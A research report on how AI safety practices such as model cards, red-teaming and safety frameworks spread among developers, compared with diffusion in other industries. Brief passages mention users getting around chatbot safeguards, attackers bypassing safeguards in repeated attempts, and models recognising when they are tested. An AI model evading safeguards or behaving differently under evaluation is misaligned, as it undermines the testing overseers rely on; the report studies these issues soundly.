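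Commitment is harder to reproduce among AI developers. The confederates in the naming game kept using the new name as instructed, however often they failed to match their partners. In groups with too few confederates, the players they had won over eventually went back to the old name. A developer that goes first risks its own money, and it can usually revise or drop a voluntary practice. If adoption requires three companies and one of the first three withdraws, it may collapse, much as the old name survived when a group was one confederate short. A company bound by contract or law to continue the practice is the closest equivalent to a confederate.

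The reinforcement effect is more likely to apply to companies than any particular tipping-point percentage. Joining a forum and redeeming a coupon take almost no effort, yet people responded much more to two contacts than to one. Neither experiment varied the effort required, but a second adopter should matter at least as much when a practice is expensive or its value is unclear. If one developer hosts embedded evaluators without harm, its rivals may attribute that to its unusual culture or customers. That explanation would be harder to believe if a second developer with a different business did the same. A second adopter is less convincing if both companies acted at a government's request, because their choices are then not independent evidence that the practice is worthwhile.

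## How practices spread among firms in other industries

Studies of other industries and of city governments follow real organisations over many years, so they are a closer match for AI developers than experiments on individuals. But the researchers did not choose which organisations adopted a practice first, which makes it hard to prove that one organisation's choice caused another's.

### Two defences against takeovers

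In the 1980s, investors tried to buy many large American companies against their managers' wishes, and boards responded with two defences. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a hostile bidder's stake passes a set level, which makes the takeover far more expensive. A golden parachute is a contract that pays executives a large sum if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

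In *Agents Without Principles*, Davis (1991) followed the adoption of poison pills by Fortune 500 companies from July 1984 to August 1989. Davis found that the pill's rapid spread was partly explained by companies' own circumstances, such as who owned their shares, and partly by the idea passing between companies with a director in common.

Davis and Greve (1997) compared how the two takeover defences spread in *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s*. Poison pills spread quickly, mainly between companies that shared directors, while golden parachutes spread slowly, and companies tended to follow others nearby. This difference is plausible because a director who has voted for a pill can explain it to another board, while executives probably compare their contracts with those of other local executives.

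Comparing two practices in the same group of companies is a good design. The wave of takeovers gave companies a reason to adopt both, but it can't explain why one spread through shared directors and the other spread among companies near each other. The comparison doesn't rule out every common cause, though. In November 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the poison pill, which lowered the legal risk of adopting it for all companies incorporated there at once.

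Chu and Davis (2016) found that American companies had come to share fewer directors, and that sharing directors with earlier adopters no longer explained how practices spread. Practices could hardly spread this way among rival AI developers anyway, because American antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies.

### Early and late reformers

American cities once gave many jobs to supporters of the party that had won the last election. Civil service reform replaced this with hiring by exam and protected staff from being fired for political reasons. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) traced its adoption from 1880 to 1935 in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*.

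Where a state required civil service reform, its cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and characteristics such as a city's share of immigrants predicted adoption only at first. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early cities had practical reasons to reform, while later ones reformed because people had come to expect it of a well-run city.

The evidence about the later cities is indirect, because it rests on city characteristics no longer predicting adoption. That could also happen if the cities with the strongest practical reasons had already adopted and the rest were too similar for those characteristics to distinguish them, or if the later cities had practical reasons that nobody measured. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* found that in 252 cities between 1900 and 1940, state and local factors, including home rule, at-large elections and city size, largely determined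 when and where reform happened. *Civil Service Adoption in America*, which covers more than 1,000 cities, found that cities with early firefighters' organisations were significantly more likely to adopt. City employees may have campaigned for the reform because it protected their jobs.

In 1939, Congress required state and local governments to hire on merit for jobs administering certain federal funds. Many of the governments that adopted a civil service from 1940 onwards probably did so to comply. An analysis of adoptions after 1939 that ignored this requirement would overstate how much cities copied one another.

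If AI developers resemble these cities, the companies that adopt a safety practice late are the most likely to adopt it on paper without following it, because they mainly want the approval it brings.

### Joining without improving

The chemical industry is the best-documented large-scale case of decoupling, in which firms formally adopt a practice but don't carry it out. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association in the United States launched the Responsible Care programme to improve its members' safety and environmental record, and the public's view of them.

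King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to join the program, but most chemical companies were not members. Of about 1,500 firms in the data, 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Adoption in 1990 was therefore 100 percent among association members but about 9 percent among all firms in the data. Because the members were large, they owned roughly a third of all facilities.

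The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but set no targets for cutting pollution. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

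King and Lenox measured results using the emissions that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They had data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

The companies that joined tended to be bigger, better known and more focused on chemicals, and they polluted more than similar companies. After joining, they cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They found no sign in any of their tests that membership sped up improvement.

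Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, so someone who looked only at members could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, both of which affected members and non-members alike.

Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members' rate of improvement stayed about the same. One interpretation King and Lenox offered is that the programme drew outside attention to companies that had not joined, in which case membership partly protected companies from that attention. They acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were at the start.

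Later research has not settled how well such programmes work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite that paper and King and Lenox's as finding voluntary programmes counter-productive, but they also cite others that found them quite effective. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found more favourable evidence on accidents at Responsible Care plants. This may be because an explosion hurts the company that causes it, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

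According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the association eventually made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation.

American nuclear power had both. King and Lenox describe how its industry body twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and regulation limited competition among the operators. AI developers are also few, but they compete much harder.

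### Practices that change on the way

Ansari, Fiss and Zajac argue in *Made to Fit* (2010) that companies rarely adopt a practice in the same form, because they reshape it to suit their technology, culture and internal politics. A count of adopters misses these differences. The paper describes each company's version by its fidelity, which is how closely it resembles the version it came from, and its extensiveness, which is how fully the company puts it into effect. An AI developer that copied a rival's red-teaming method exactly but used it on only one model would score high on fidelity and low on extensiveness. A developer that designed its own tests and ran them before every release would score low on fidelity and high on extensiveness.

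Ansari and colleagues give the example of total quality management, a set of methods for reducing defects that became fashionable in the 1980s. Zbaracki (1998) compared how organisations talked about it with how they used it, and found that each had adapted it differently.

A company may change a practice because the original wouldn't work there, and the new version may be better, so such changes are not necessarily decoupling. A researcher who scored companies only on how closely they matched the first adopter would give low scores to useful improvements and high scores to practices copied only on paper. The chemical study avoided this problem by measuring emissions instead of conformity to the codes.

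### One curve, several causes

The S-shaped curve that liberal policies followed is no proof of contagion, because organisations that ignore one another completely can produce the same curve.

Suppose twelve companies adopt a practice over six quarters. In one scenario, they copy one another, and each adopts once the total number of adopters at the end of the previous quarter reaches its threshold. In the other, they decide independently. The practice costs 6 units in the first quarter and gets one unit cheaper each quarter as tools improve, and each company adopts when the cost falls to the most it will pay.

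| Quarter | New adopters | Total | Their threshold, if companies copy | The most they will pay, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

A law that reached one company in the first quarter, two in the second and so on would also produce the same totals. The explanations predict different outcomes only if the first company never adopts. In that case, nobody else adopts if the companies copy one another, but the other eleven still adopt on schedule if they are responding to cost or to a law. The distinction therefore matters to anyone who hopes to start a cascade by persuading a single developer.

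Some researchers use the shape of adoption curves as evidence of how a practice spread. *Modeling diffusion of multiple innovations via multilevel diffusion curves*, which studies bribery in pop radio, treats an S-curve as a sign of internal spread and a curve that rises fastest at the start as a sign of an outside push. This works when the push reaches everyone at full strength from the beginning. But a push that builds gradually, such as a falling cost or growing public pressure, can also produce an S-curve.

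Knowing which companies are connected helps, but it introduces a third possible explanation, that connected companies adopt practices one after another because they are alike. In *Service adoption spreading in online social networks*, Iñiguez, Ruan and colleagues (2017) used an unusually complete record of 510 million Skype users, including the date each one first bought calling credit. When people first bought credit, on average 19 percent of their contacts had already bought it. Even so, Iñiguez and colleagues warned that influence, similarity and the environment can all produce the same large-scale pattern.

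### The tetracycline case

For decades, the standard example of contagion was *Medical Innovation* (1966), a study of doctors by Coleman, Katz and Menzel. It used prescription records to find when 125 general practitioners in four small Illinois cities first prescribed tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953. Interviewers also asked doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed medicine with and up to three they asked for advice. Doctors seemed to adopt the drug after their contacts did, and other researchers used the data to test theories of influence. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, concluded that contagion had not been the dominant factor, but still examined what form it took.

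Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, asked whether these doctors had needed their colleagues' reassurance. Tetracycline was chemically similar to two successful antibiotics already on the market. It had fewer side effects than its three main competitors and cost the same. Lederle, the first company to sell it, also promoted it heavily. In the first year, Lederle budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States, about two a week, along with 26 advertisements in the country's leading medical journal and constant visits from sales representatives.

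The doctors' own accounts partly supported this. When asked what had first influenced them, 57 percent named sales representatives and 7 percent named colleagues. But 28 percent named colleagues as their last source of information before adopting, more than named any other source, while 5 percent named sales representatives.

The original researchers had largely left marketing out of their analysis. Their project began as a study for the drug company Pfizer, which wanted to know whether to keep advertising in that journal, and most of the questions about advertising concerned company newsletters. Coleman later recalled that he had never seen the four cities.

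Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three medical magazines and assumed that the effect of each page faded by 25 percent a month. They modelled the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug would do so in a given month, using 17 months of data on 121 doctors, of whom 105 eventually adopted. They measured each doctor's exposure to earlier adopters by counting direct contacts and, separately, by counting doctors who had similar relationships to third parties and might copy one another because they competed for status. They used both their own version of each measure and Burt's.

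The table shows the estimates converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a doctor with the greatest possible exposure to earlier adopters had twice the odds of adopting that month as a doctor with none, and a ratio of 1 means that exposure made no difference.

| Measure of exposure | Advertising left out | Advertising included |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts, their version | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Direct contacts, Burt's version | 3.3 | 1.7 |
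| Similar position, their version | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Similar position, Burt's version | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The results suggest contagion on every measure when advertising is left out. When it is included, none of the four figures differs from 1 by more than chance could explain, while Lederle's advertising has a clear effect with every measure.

This is strong evidence that the earlier studies had not shown contagion, but weaker evidence that there was none. One of the four figures is still 1.7, and an effect of that size could easily be missed with only 121 doctors. The advertising measure was also the same for every doctor in a given month and rose much as the number of adopters did, so anything else that grew during those months could have had a similar effect on the results. Van den Bulte and Lilien noted that a single-step model could miss the influence of colleagues if advertising first made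 doctors aware of a drug and colleagues then persuaded them to use it.

The argument over the data has continued, and a model that gives each city and month its own baseline rate of adoption again finds a significant network effect. In a separate case, *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found contagion among doctors in Manhattan even after controlling for marketing, individual salespeople and local conditions. Influence between those doctors added only about 11 percent to the effect of marketing.

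### When similar companies are connected

Data on outside pressure can't show whether connected companies adopt the same practice because they influence one another or because they are similar. Shalizi and Thomas (2011) showed why in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Homophily is the tendency of similar people or companies to form ties. If an unrecorded trait affects both who is connected to whom and who adopts a practice, one actor's adoption will help to predict its contacts' later adoptions even if they have no influence on one another.

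In a hypothetical large industry, half the companies are cautious and half are bold, and each has ties only to companies of its own type. Each year, a cautious company that has not yet adopted a safety practice has a 60 percent chance of doing so, and a bold one has a 10 percent chance. Every company decides without considering what the others do.

A researcher who can't observe caution looks at the companies that didn't adopt in the first year. In the second year, 46 percent of those whose contact had adopted do so, compared with 18 percent of those whose contact hadn't. The gap arises because a company whose contact adopted is probably cautious too, but the researcher could mistake it for strong contagion. If the researcher could record which companies were cautious, the gap would disappear, because 60 percent of cautious companies and 10 percent of bold ones would adopt regardless of what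 their contacts had done.

More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the gap, even with a million companies. The researcher has to measure the trait or find a case where something unrelated to it determined who adopted first. The coupon experiment on the phone network created such a case by randomly choosing whose friends received encouragement. Nobody can randomly assign safety practices to AI developers, and the developers with the closest ties, such as a company and one founded by its former staff, are also likely to think alike about safety.

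### A checklist for AI developers

A dozen companies are too few for the kind of statistical analysis Van den Bulte and Lilien did with 121 doctors over 17 months. Researchers will have to rely more on case-by-case evidence, and five kinds of record would make that evidence much more informative.

1. Dated adoptions. The record should show when each company decided on a practice, when it announced it and when it began to carry it out. One company can only have followed another if it had time to see what the other did and act on it. Adoptions in the same week usually have a shared deadline or a joint agreement behind them, and Iñiguez and colleagues left simultaneous adoptions out when they looked for possible influence.

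2. Dated outside shocks. These include laws, summits, accidents and demands from large customers or investors, along with the companies that each one reached. The most useful comparison is the one Tolbert and Zucker made between cities whose state required reform and cities whose state did not. If developers outside a law's reach adopt soon after those inside it, contagion becomes more likely. The record should begin when a law was first proposed, because companies often act before they have to.

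3. Non-adopters. The record should include the companies that never adopt. Responsible Care would have looked like a success without data on more than 1,300 firms outside it. A developer that saw the same rivals adopt and faced the same pressure, but did nothing, is evidence against any explanation in which either should have been enough.

4. Depth of adoption. The chemical study could measure this because the law made factories report their emissions, starting before the programme did. AI has no comparable figure for harm. Substitutes might include how many models a company tested, how long it gave its testers, and whether a bad result ever delayed a release. A company's position before it adopted matters as well, since the dirtiest chemical firms were among the likeliest to join.

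5. Reversals. If companies adopted because their rivals had, one withdrawal should make others more likely. Ansari and colleagues note that practices which spread because early adopters seemed well informed can collapse suddenly when new information arrives, while those that have become an expected part of an organisation tend to last. American cities, for instance, rarely abolished a civil service once they had one. A run of withdrawals needs the same scrutiny as a run of adoptions, because a change of government or a fall in investment could cause it without any company copying another.

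## The spread of model cards and red-teaming

Model cards and red-teaming have existed as AI safety practices long enough for researchers to check whether they spread from one developer to another. Most frontier developers now do some version of both, but this alone doesn't show whether they started because their rivals had, or whether either practice needed a critical mass.

### A proposal from 2019

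Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They asked developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

Model cards became a convention on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for anyone to download. A model's page there is nearly empty without a card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers all 74,970 models that were on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 42.8 percent had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. On average, a model with a card had about 13 times as many downloads as one without.

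Many of the cards covered very little. The table shows how many of them included each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74 percent | 81 percent |
| Limitations | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| Evaluation | 15 percent | 47 percent |
| Citation | 14 percent | 67 percent |
| Environmental impact | 2 percent | 9 percent |

Training sections were becoming more common in model cards each week, while most other sections, including those on limitations, were becoming rarer. Someone who only counted the cards would have seen fast progress over the same period.

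### A platform default or an example to copy

People who upload models may write model cards because they see other people's, or because the website and its tools prompt them to. A platform default is a shared cause, since it reaches every uploader regardless of what the others do.

Of the 639 model cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 used the exact wording of a default template from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card. Without those tools, only 97 of the 32,111 cards, or 0.3 percent, would have had the section. Hugging Face's standard training software can also draft a card. It fills in the training settings but leaves placeholders for the model's uses and limitations, which is probably one reason so many cards describe training and so few describe limitations.

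Cards have since become more common but not much more informative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67 percent of the roughly 2 million models it covered on the site. In January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models had one, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). But *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 model records and found that the documentation that should come from the card was on average only 19.5 percent complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found that over 90 percent described the model's architecture, while about 60 percent named uses to avoid.

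*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites earlier research which found that Hugging Face had the poorest documentation of the major platforms. A default template that makes model cards easy to produce, without making them any better, would explain this finding, because it brings in many authors who would otherwise have written nothing, and most of them write little.

The default can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the models had no card in 2022 even though everyone had access to the same website and tools. Some developers probably wrote cards because users wanted them. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Good cards may attract users, or developers of popular models may put more effort into documentation.

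Liang and colleagues tested whether adding a model card increases downloads. In November 2022 a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared these models with 92 similar ones. Weekly downloads rose by 29 percent in one batch of 16 models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 48 percent. They rose by only 2 percent in the other 26, which had received their cards a week earlier, about the same as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have held back the earlier batch. But Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both uploads, so the effect of a card on downloads remains uncertain.

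None of these studies recorded which uploaders knew or followed one another, so they can't rule out peer influence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* compared the text of the 500 cards and found that several developers had a recognisable style. This is weak evidence against close copying between companies, since companies with different products would write somewhat differently anyway. The platform default explains the number of cards better than peer influence does, and user demand plausibly explains why popular models have better cards.

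### From model cards to system cards

The default doesn't apply to the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep on their own servers. Those companies write their documents from scratch and publish them on their own websites, so imitation could matter more among them.

OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019, the year of the original proposal, and another for GPT-3 in 2020. In April 2022 it released a longer document for its image generator DALL·E 2, which it called a system card because the document also covered the filters and access rules around the model. It published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 in July 2023 and began using the name "system card" in February 2025, while Google continued to use "model card" for its Gemini 2.5 models.

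Anthropic's renaming of its cards suggests that it borrowed from OpenAI's format. But it had already been publishing cards under the old name for a year and a half, so the borrowing can't explain why it began publishing them. The order in which the companies published their first cards doesn't show why either, since each published its first when it had a major model to release.

AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf with limited supervision. Most companies that build them have not followed the public example set by developers that publish system cards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Only four, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had their own system cards, and for 25 of the 30, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models that have system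 cards, but an agent's tools and permissions create risks that a test of the underlying model can miss.

### The lapses of 2025

In 2025 several companies released major models without a model card or published the card only later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

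Three lapses in four months could be the start of a reverse cascade, in which each company felt freer to skip the card because another had. The lapses could also have a shared cause, since all three companies were under pressure to release quickly. The practice of publishing cards did not collapse, however. OpenAI published a system card for its o3 model two days after releasing GPT-4.1, and Anthropic released Claude 4 in May with a card on the same day.

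A broader measure of openness, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, fell much further. It scores companies on whether they disclose 100 items about how they build, test and distribute their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average had dropped from 58 to about 41 in a year. However, the index's three editions differ in several ways.

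| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports the companies wrote for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the change in method, because companies used their reports to disclose information they had never published. In 2025 the researchers made many items stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. The fall from 58 to 41 therefore doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed.

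Some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stricter items also can't easily explain why some companies' scores fell much more than others'. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral and Anthropic both stopped writing reports for the index, yet Mistral lost over seven times as many points. Meta wrote a report and still lost half its score.

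Contagion is a poor explanation for the drop in participation from 14 companies to seven. The researchers approached all the companies in late April 2025 and gave those that agreed four to six weeks to prepare a report, so a company had little chance to see what its rivals decided. Of the companies that declined, one said it was not really an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

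Wan and colleagues attribute the large differences in scores mainly to how much each company values transparency. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 in the same market and year. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum all landed in the middle, which the researchers take as a sign that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. This would be a weak form of peer influence that sets only a minimum.

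They also found that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much the same things, with Anthropic disclosing all but two of the items OpenAI did. Influence between them could explain this, but so could homophily, since the two companies have similar businesses and a shared history.

Companies are also selective about what they document. Twelve of the 13 published results on what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. According to Wan and colleagues, good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could be used against the company in court. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* similarly found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

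### Red-teaming before the White House pledge

The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. Computer-security specialists adopted it for people who try to break into an organisation's systems with its permission. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, before chatbots based on large language models existed as products.

Two papers in 2022 applied red-teaming to language models. In February, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which one model wrote test questions for a chatbot and drew out tens of thousands of offensive replies. In August, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They had paid people to attack models of several sizes, and released almost 39,000 of the attacks for other researchers to study. Between the two papers, OpenAI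 had outside specialists test DALL·E 2 before its release.

Ethan Perez, the first author of the DeepMind paper, was also an author of the Anthropic one. This is good evidence that know-how moved between the two developers through a person, as in a simple contagion, but weaker evidence that Anthropic took up red-teaming because DeepMind had. The companies all drew on the same security profession, and anyone who ran a public chatbot had reason to look for faults even without a rival's example. Within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were posting ways around its safeguards online.

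In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to have both insiders and outsiders red-team their models. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were already red-teaming AI systems before seven companies signed the pledge together at a government's invitation, so the pledge can't have been the common cause that started them. It also required little at first. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a signer that never overtook the leaders would never have had to act. In September the White House extended it to any model more powerful than the signer's own previous best.

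### How far the signers kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. The 16 signers met 53 percent of the items on average. OpenAI met the most (83 percent) and Apple the fewest (13 percent).

The companies scored highest, at 92 percent, on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them. But half of the companies made no models that produce either, and the researchers gave them full credit by default. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives that average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, depending on whether Palantir is counted as meeting none or all of the items.

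Red-teaming came near the bottom, at 35 percent. Seven companies showed evidence of red-teaming by their own staff and eight by outsiders. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had covered all the risks in the pledge, which range from biological weapons and hacking to discrimination and models that copy themselves. Six of the 16 companies met none of the three red-teaming items.

These scores measure what companies published, and a company could have done more in private. Small differences in wording also affected the scores. IBM got no credit for red-teaming but got credit for reporting on adversarial testing, which is much the same thing. The two people who scored each item disagreed on about a quarter of the items before discussing them.

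Companies that signed earlier did better. The red-teaming figures in the table are averages of the scores Wang and colleagues gave each company.

| Date of signing | Companies | All commitments | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69 percent | 57 percent |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45 percent | 21 percent |
| July 2024 | 1 | 13 percent | 0 percent |

This resembles Tolbert and Zucker's account of American cities, in which early adopters had practical reasons and later ones wanted to look respectable. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Several later signers, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are mainly users or suppliers of AI, so red-teaming a frontier model had little to do with their work. Nvidia, which does train large models, met two of the three red-teaming items despite signing in September.

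Members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored higher, at 74 percent overall against 41 percent for the others. Influence within the Forum is one possible reason, but its six members are the July signers without Inflection, so the data can hardly separate membership from early signing, or either from size and resources. Inflection's score of 37 percent, close to that of the later signers, is only weak evidence for the Forum's influence, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff months before the period ended.

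The study also has no earlier scores, so it can't show whether signing led any company to do more red-teaming.

### One name for very different tests

By 2026 red-teaming was standard practice at the leading companies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that frontier developers use both their own staff and outside specialists to red-team models before release, and that they summarise the findings in system cards. Nobody has published a full count of how many of the few dozen developers red-team their models. The closest figure comes from the Transparency Index, in which five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks.

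Model cards and red-teaming vary far more in content than their names suggest. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises many test summaries for describing methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Testers also tend to stop once a model produces something harmful, without checking whether a person could use it. Nvidia's safety framework promises red-teaming "at a relatively high frequency" during development but sets no intervals, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework a score of zero for how often it commits Nvidia to evaluating its models.

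The amount of effort put into red-teaming matters because many faults appear only after repeated attempts. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers can bypass a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7 percent chance. A tester who stopped after three attempts would then find nothing about four times out of five, and the company could still truthfully say that it had red-teamed the model.

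Thorough testing can change what a company does. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with stronger safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. But such tests are getting harder to run well. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, so a company could learn less from the same tests.

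### Why neither practice needed a critical mass

Model cards are public, and they spread with the help of a popular website that built them into its pages. Red-teaming happens mostly in private and requires experience, so it spread through a profession, published papers and people who changed jobs. Early adopters of both practices influenced later ones by making adoption easier, but that doesn't mean the later adopters had been waiting for a rival to go first.

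As the earlier ranking suggested, neither model cards nor basic red-teaming needs a critical mass, because a developer can gain from either even if no rival has adopted it. This is consistent with the Hugging Face trial, in which model cards took little time to write and may have increased downloads.

Companies can also decide how much red-teaming to do and how much to disclose in a model card. A developer that can't manage six weeks of testing can do one, and a developer that fears lawsuits can leave its worst results out of the card. Outsiders can't easily tell the difference, so the company keeps much of the reputational benefit. A company can therefore reduce a practice until it is worth adopting even if no other company does, which is why these practices are so often widely adopted but thin in content.

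A light version of a practice may even make the thorough version harder to spread. In the earlier example, a company had a private gain of 5 and a direct cost of 3, and lost 0.5 to each rival that hadn't adopted the practice. It was willing to adopt once seven rivals had. Suppose a light version brings a gain of 2, has a direct cost of 0.5 and loses the company no ground to rivals. Every company adopts it at once and is 1.5 better off. The thorough version now has to be worth at least 1.5 instead of zero, which happens only when ten rivals have adopted it. These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. Whenever a light version leaves companies better off, it raises the critical mass for the thorough one, unless customers or regulators can tell the two apart. The light version here does nothing for rivals, so it can't serve as the stepping stone Schelling described.

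### Evidence that would contradict this reading

The claim that companies adopted these practices for their own reasons could become as hard to disprove as a threshold model fitted after the event, if whether a company adopts a practice is taken as proof of whether it found the practice worthwhile. Several kinds of evidence could still count against the claim.

Internal records would be the most direct evidence that developers had thresholds above zero, meaning that they would adopt a practice only after some others had. Emails or minutes might show, for example, that several developers decided against system cards or red-teaming and changed their minds only after two or three rivals had gone ahead. A long stall that ended when one more company adopted, without a new law or incident, would also suggest thresholds above zero. The known dates show no such stall among the leading companies,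 but they are publication dates, which are weak evidence of when each company made its decision.

Hugging Face could test how much its automatic draft matters by switching it off for a random half of new uploaders. If the draft explains most of the spread, far fewer people in that half would write a card. If the number hardly changed, and people whose collaborators wrote cards were much more likely to write their own, peer influence would be the better explanation. If a larger version of the 42-model trial found that good cards brought no extra downloads, authors would need another reason to write them, and their peers' expectations would be an obvious candidate.

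A run of withdrawals would also count against it, for instance if a market leader stopped publishing system cards for a year and other developers followed without a shared reason. The lapses of 2025 were too short to show this, and a clear example is less likely now that laws require some developers to publish safety reports.

The argument also applies only to the light versions of these practices. At the end of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only signers with public evidence of red-teaming for every risk in the White House pledge. If Google, Meta and Microsoft waited to see both companies do this for several releases and then followed in quick succession, thorough red-teaming would have a critical mass even though red-teaming in general did not.

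## The spread of frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework can oblige a company to hold back a model or stop developing it, so a company might reasonably want to see several rivals publish one first. Publishing a thin model card or running a short round of red-teaming carries little risk for a developer, whatever its rivals do. The spread of frameworks is also better documented than that of the other practices, since at least the month of publication is known for almost every company that has published one.

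### Twelve publishers in eighteen months

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic (2023) published the first one on 19 September. OpenAI followed in December with a version it labelled a beta. Google DeepMind presented its framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

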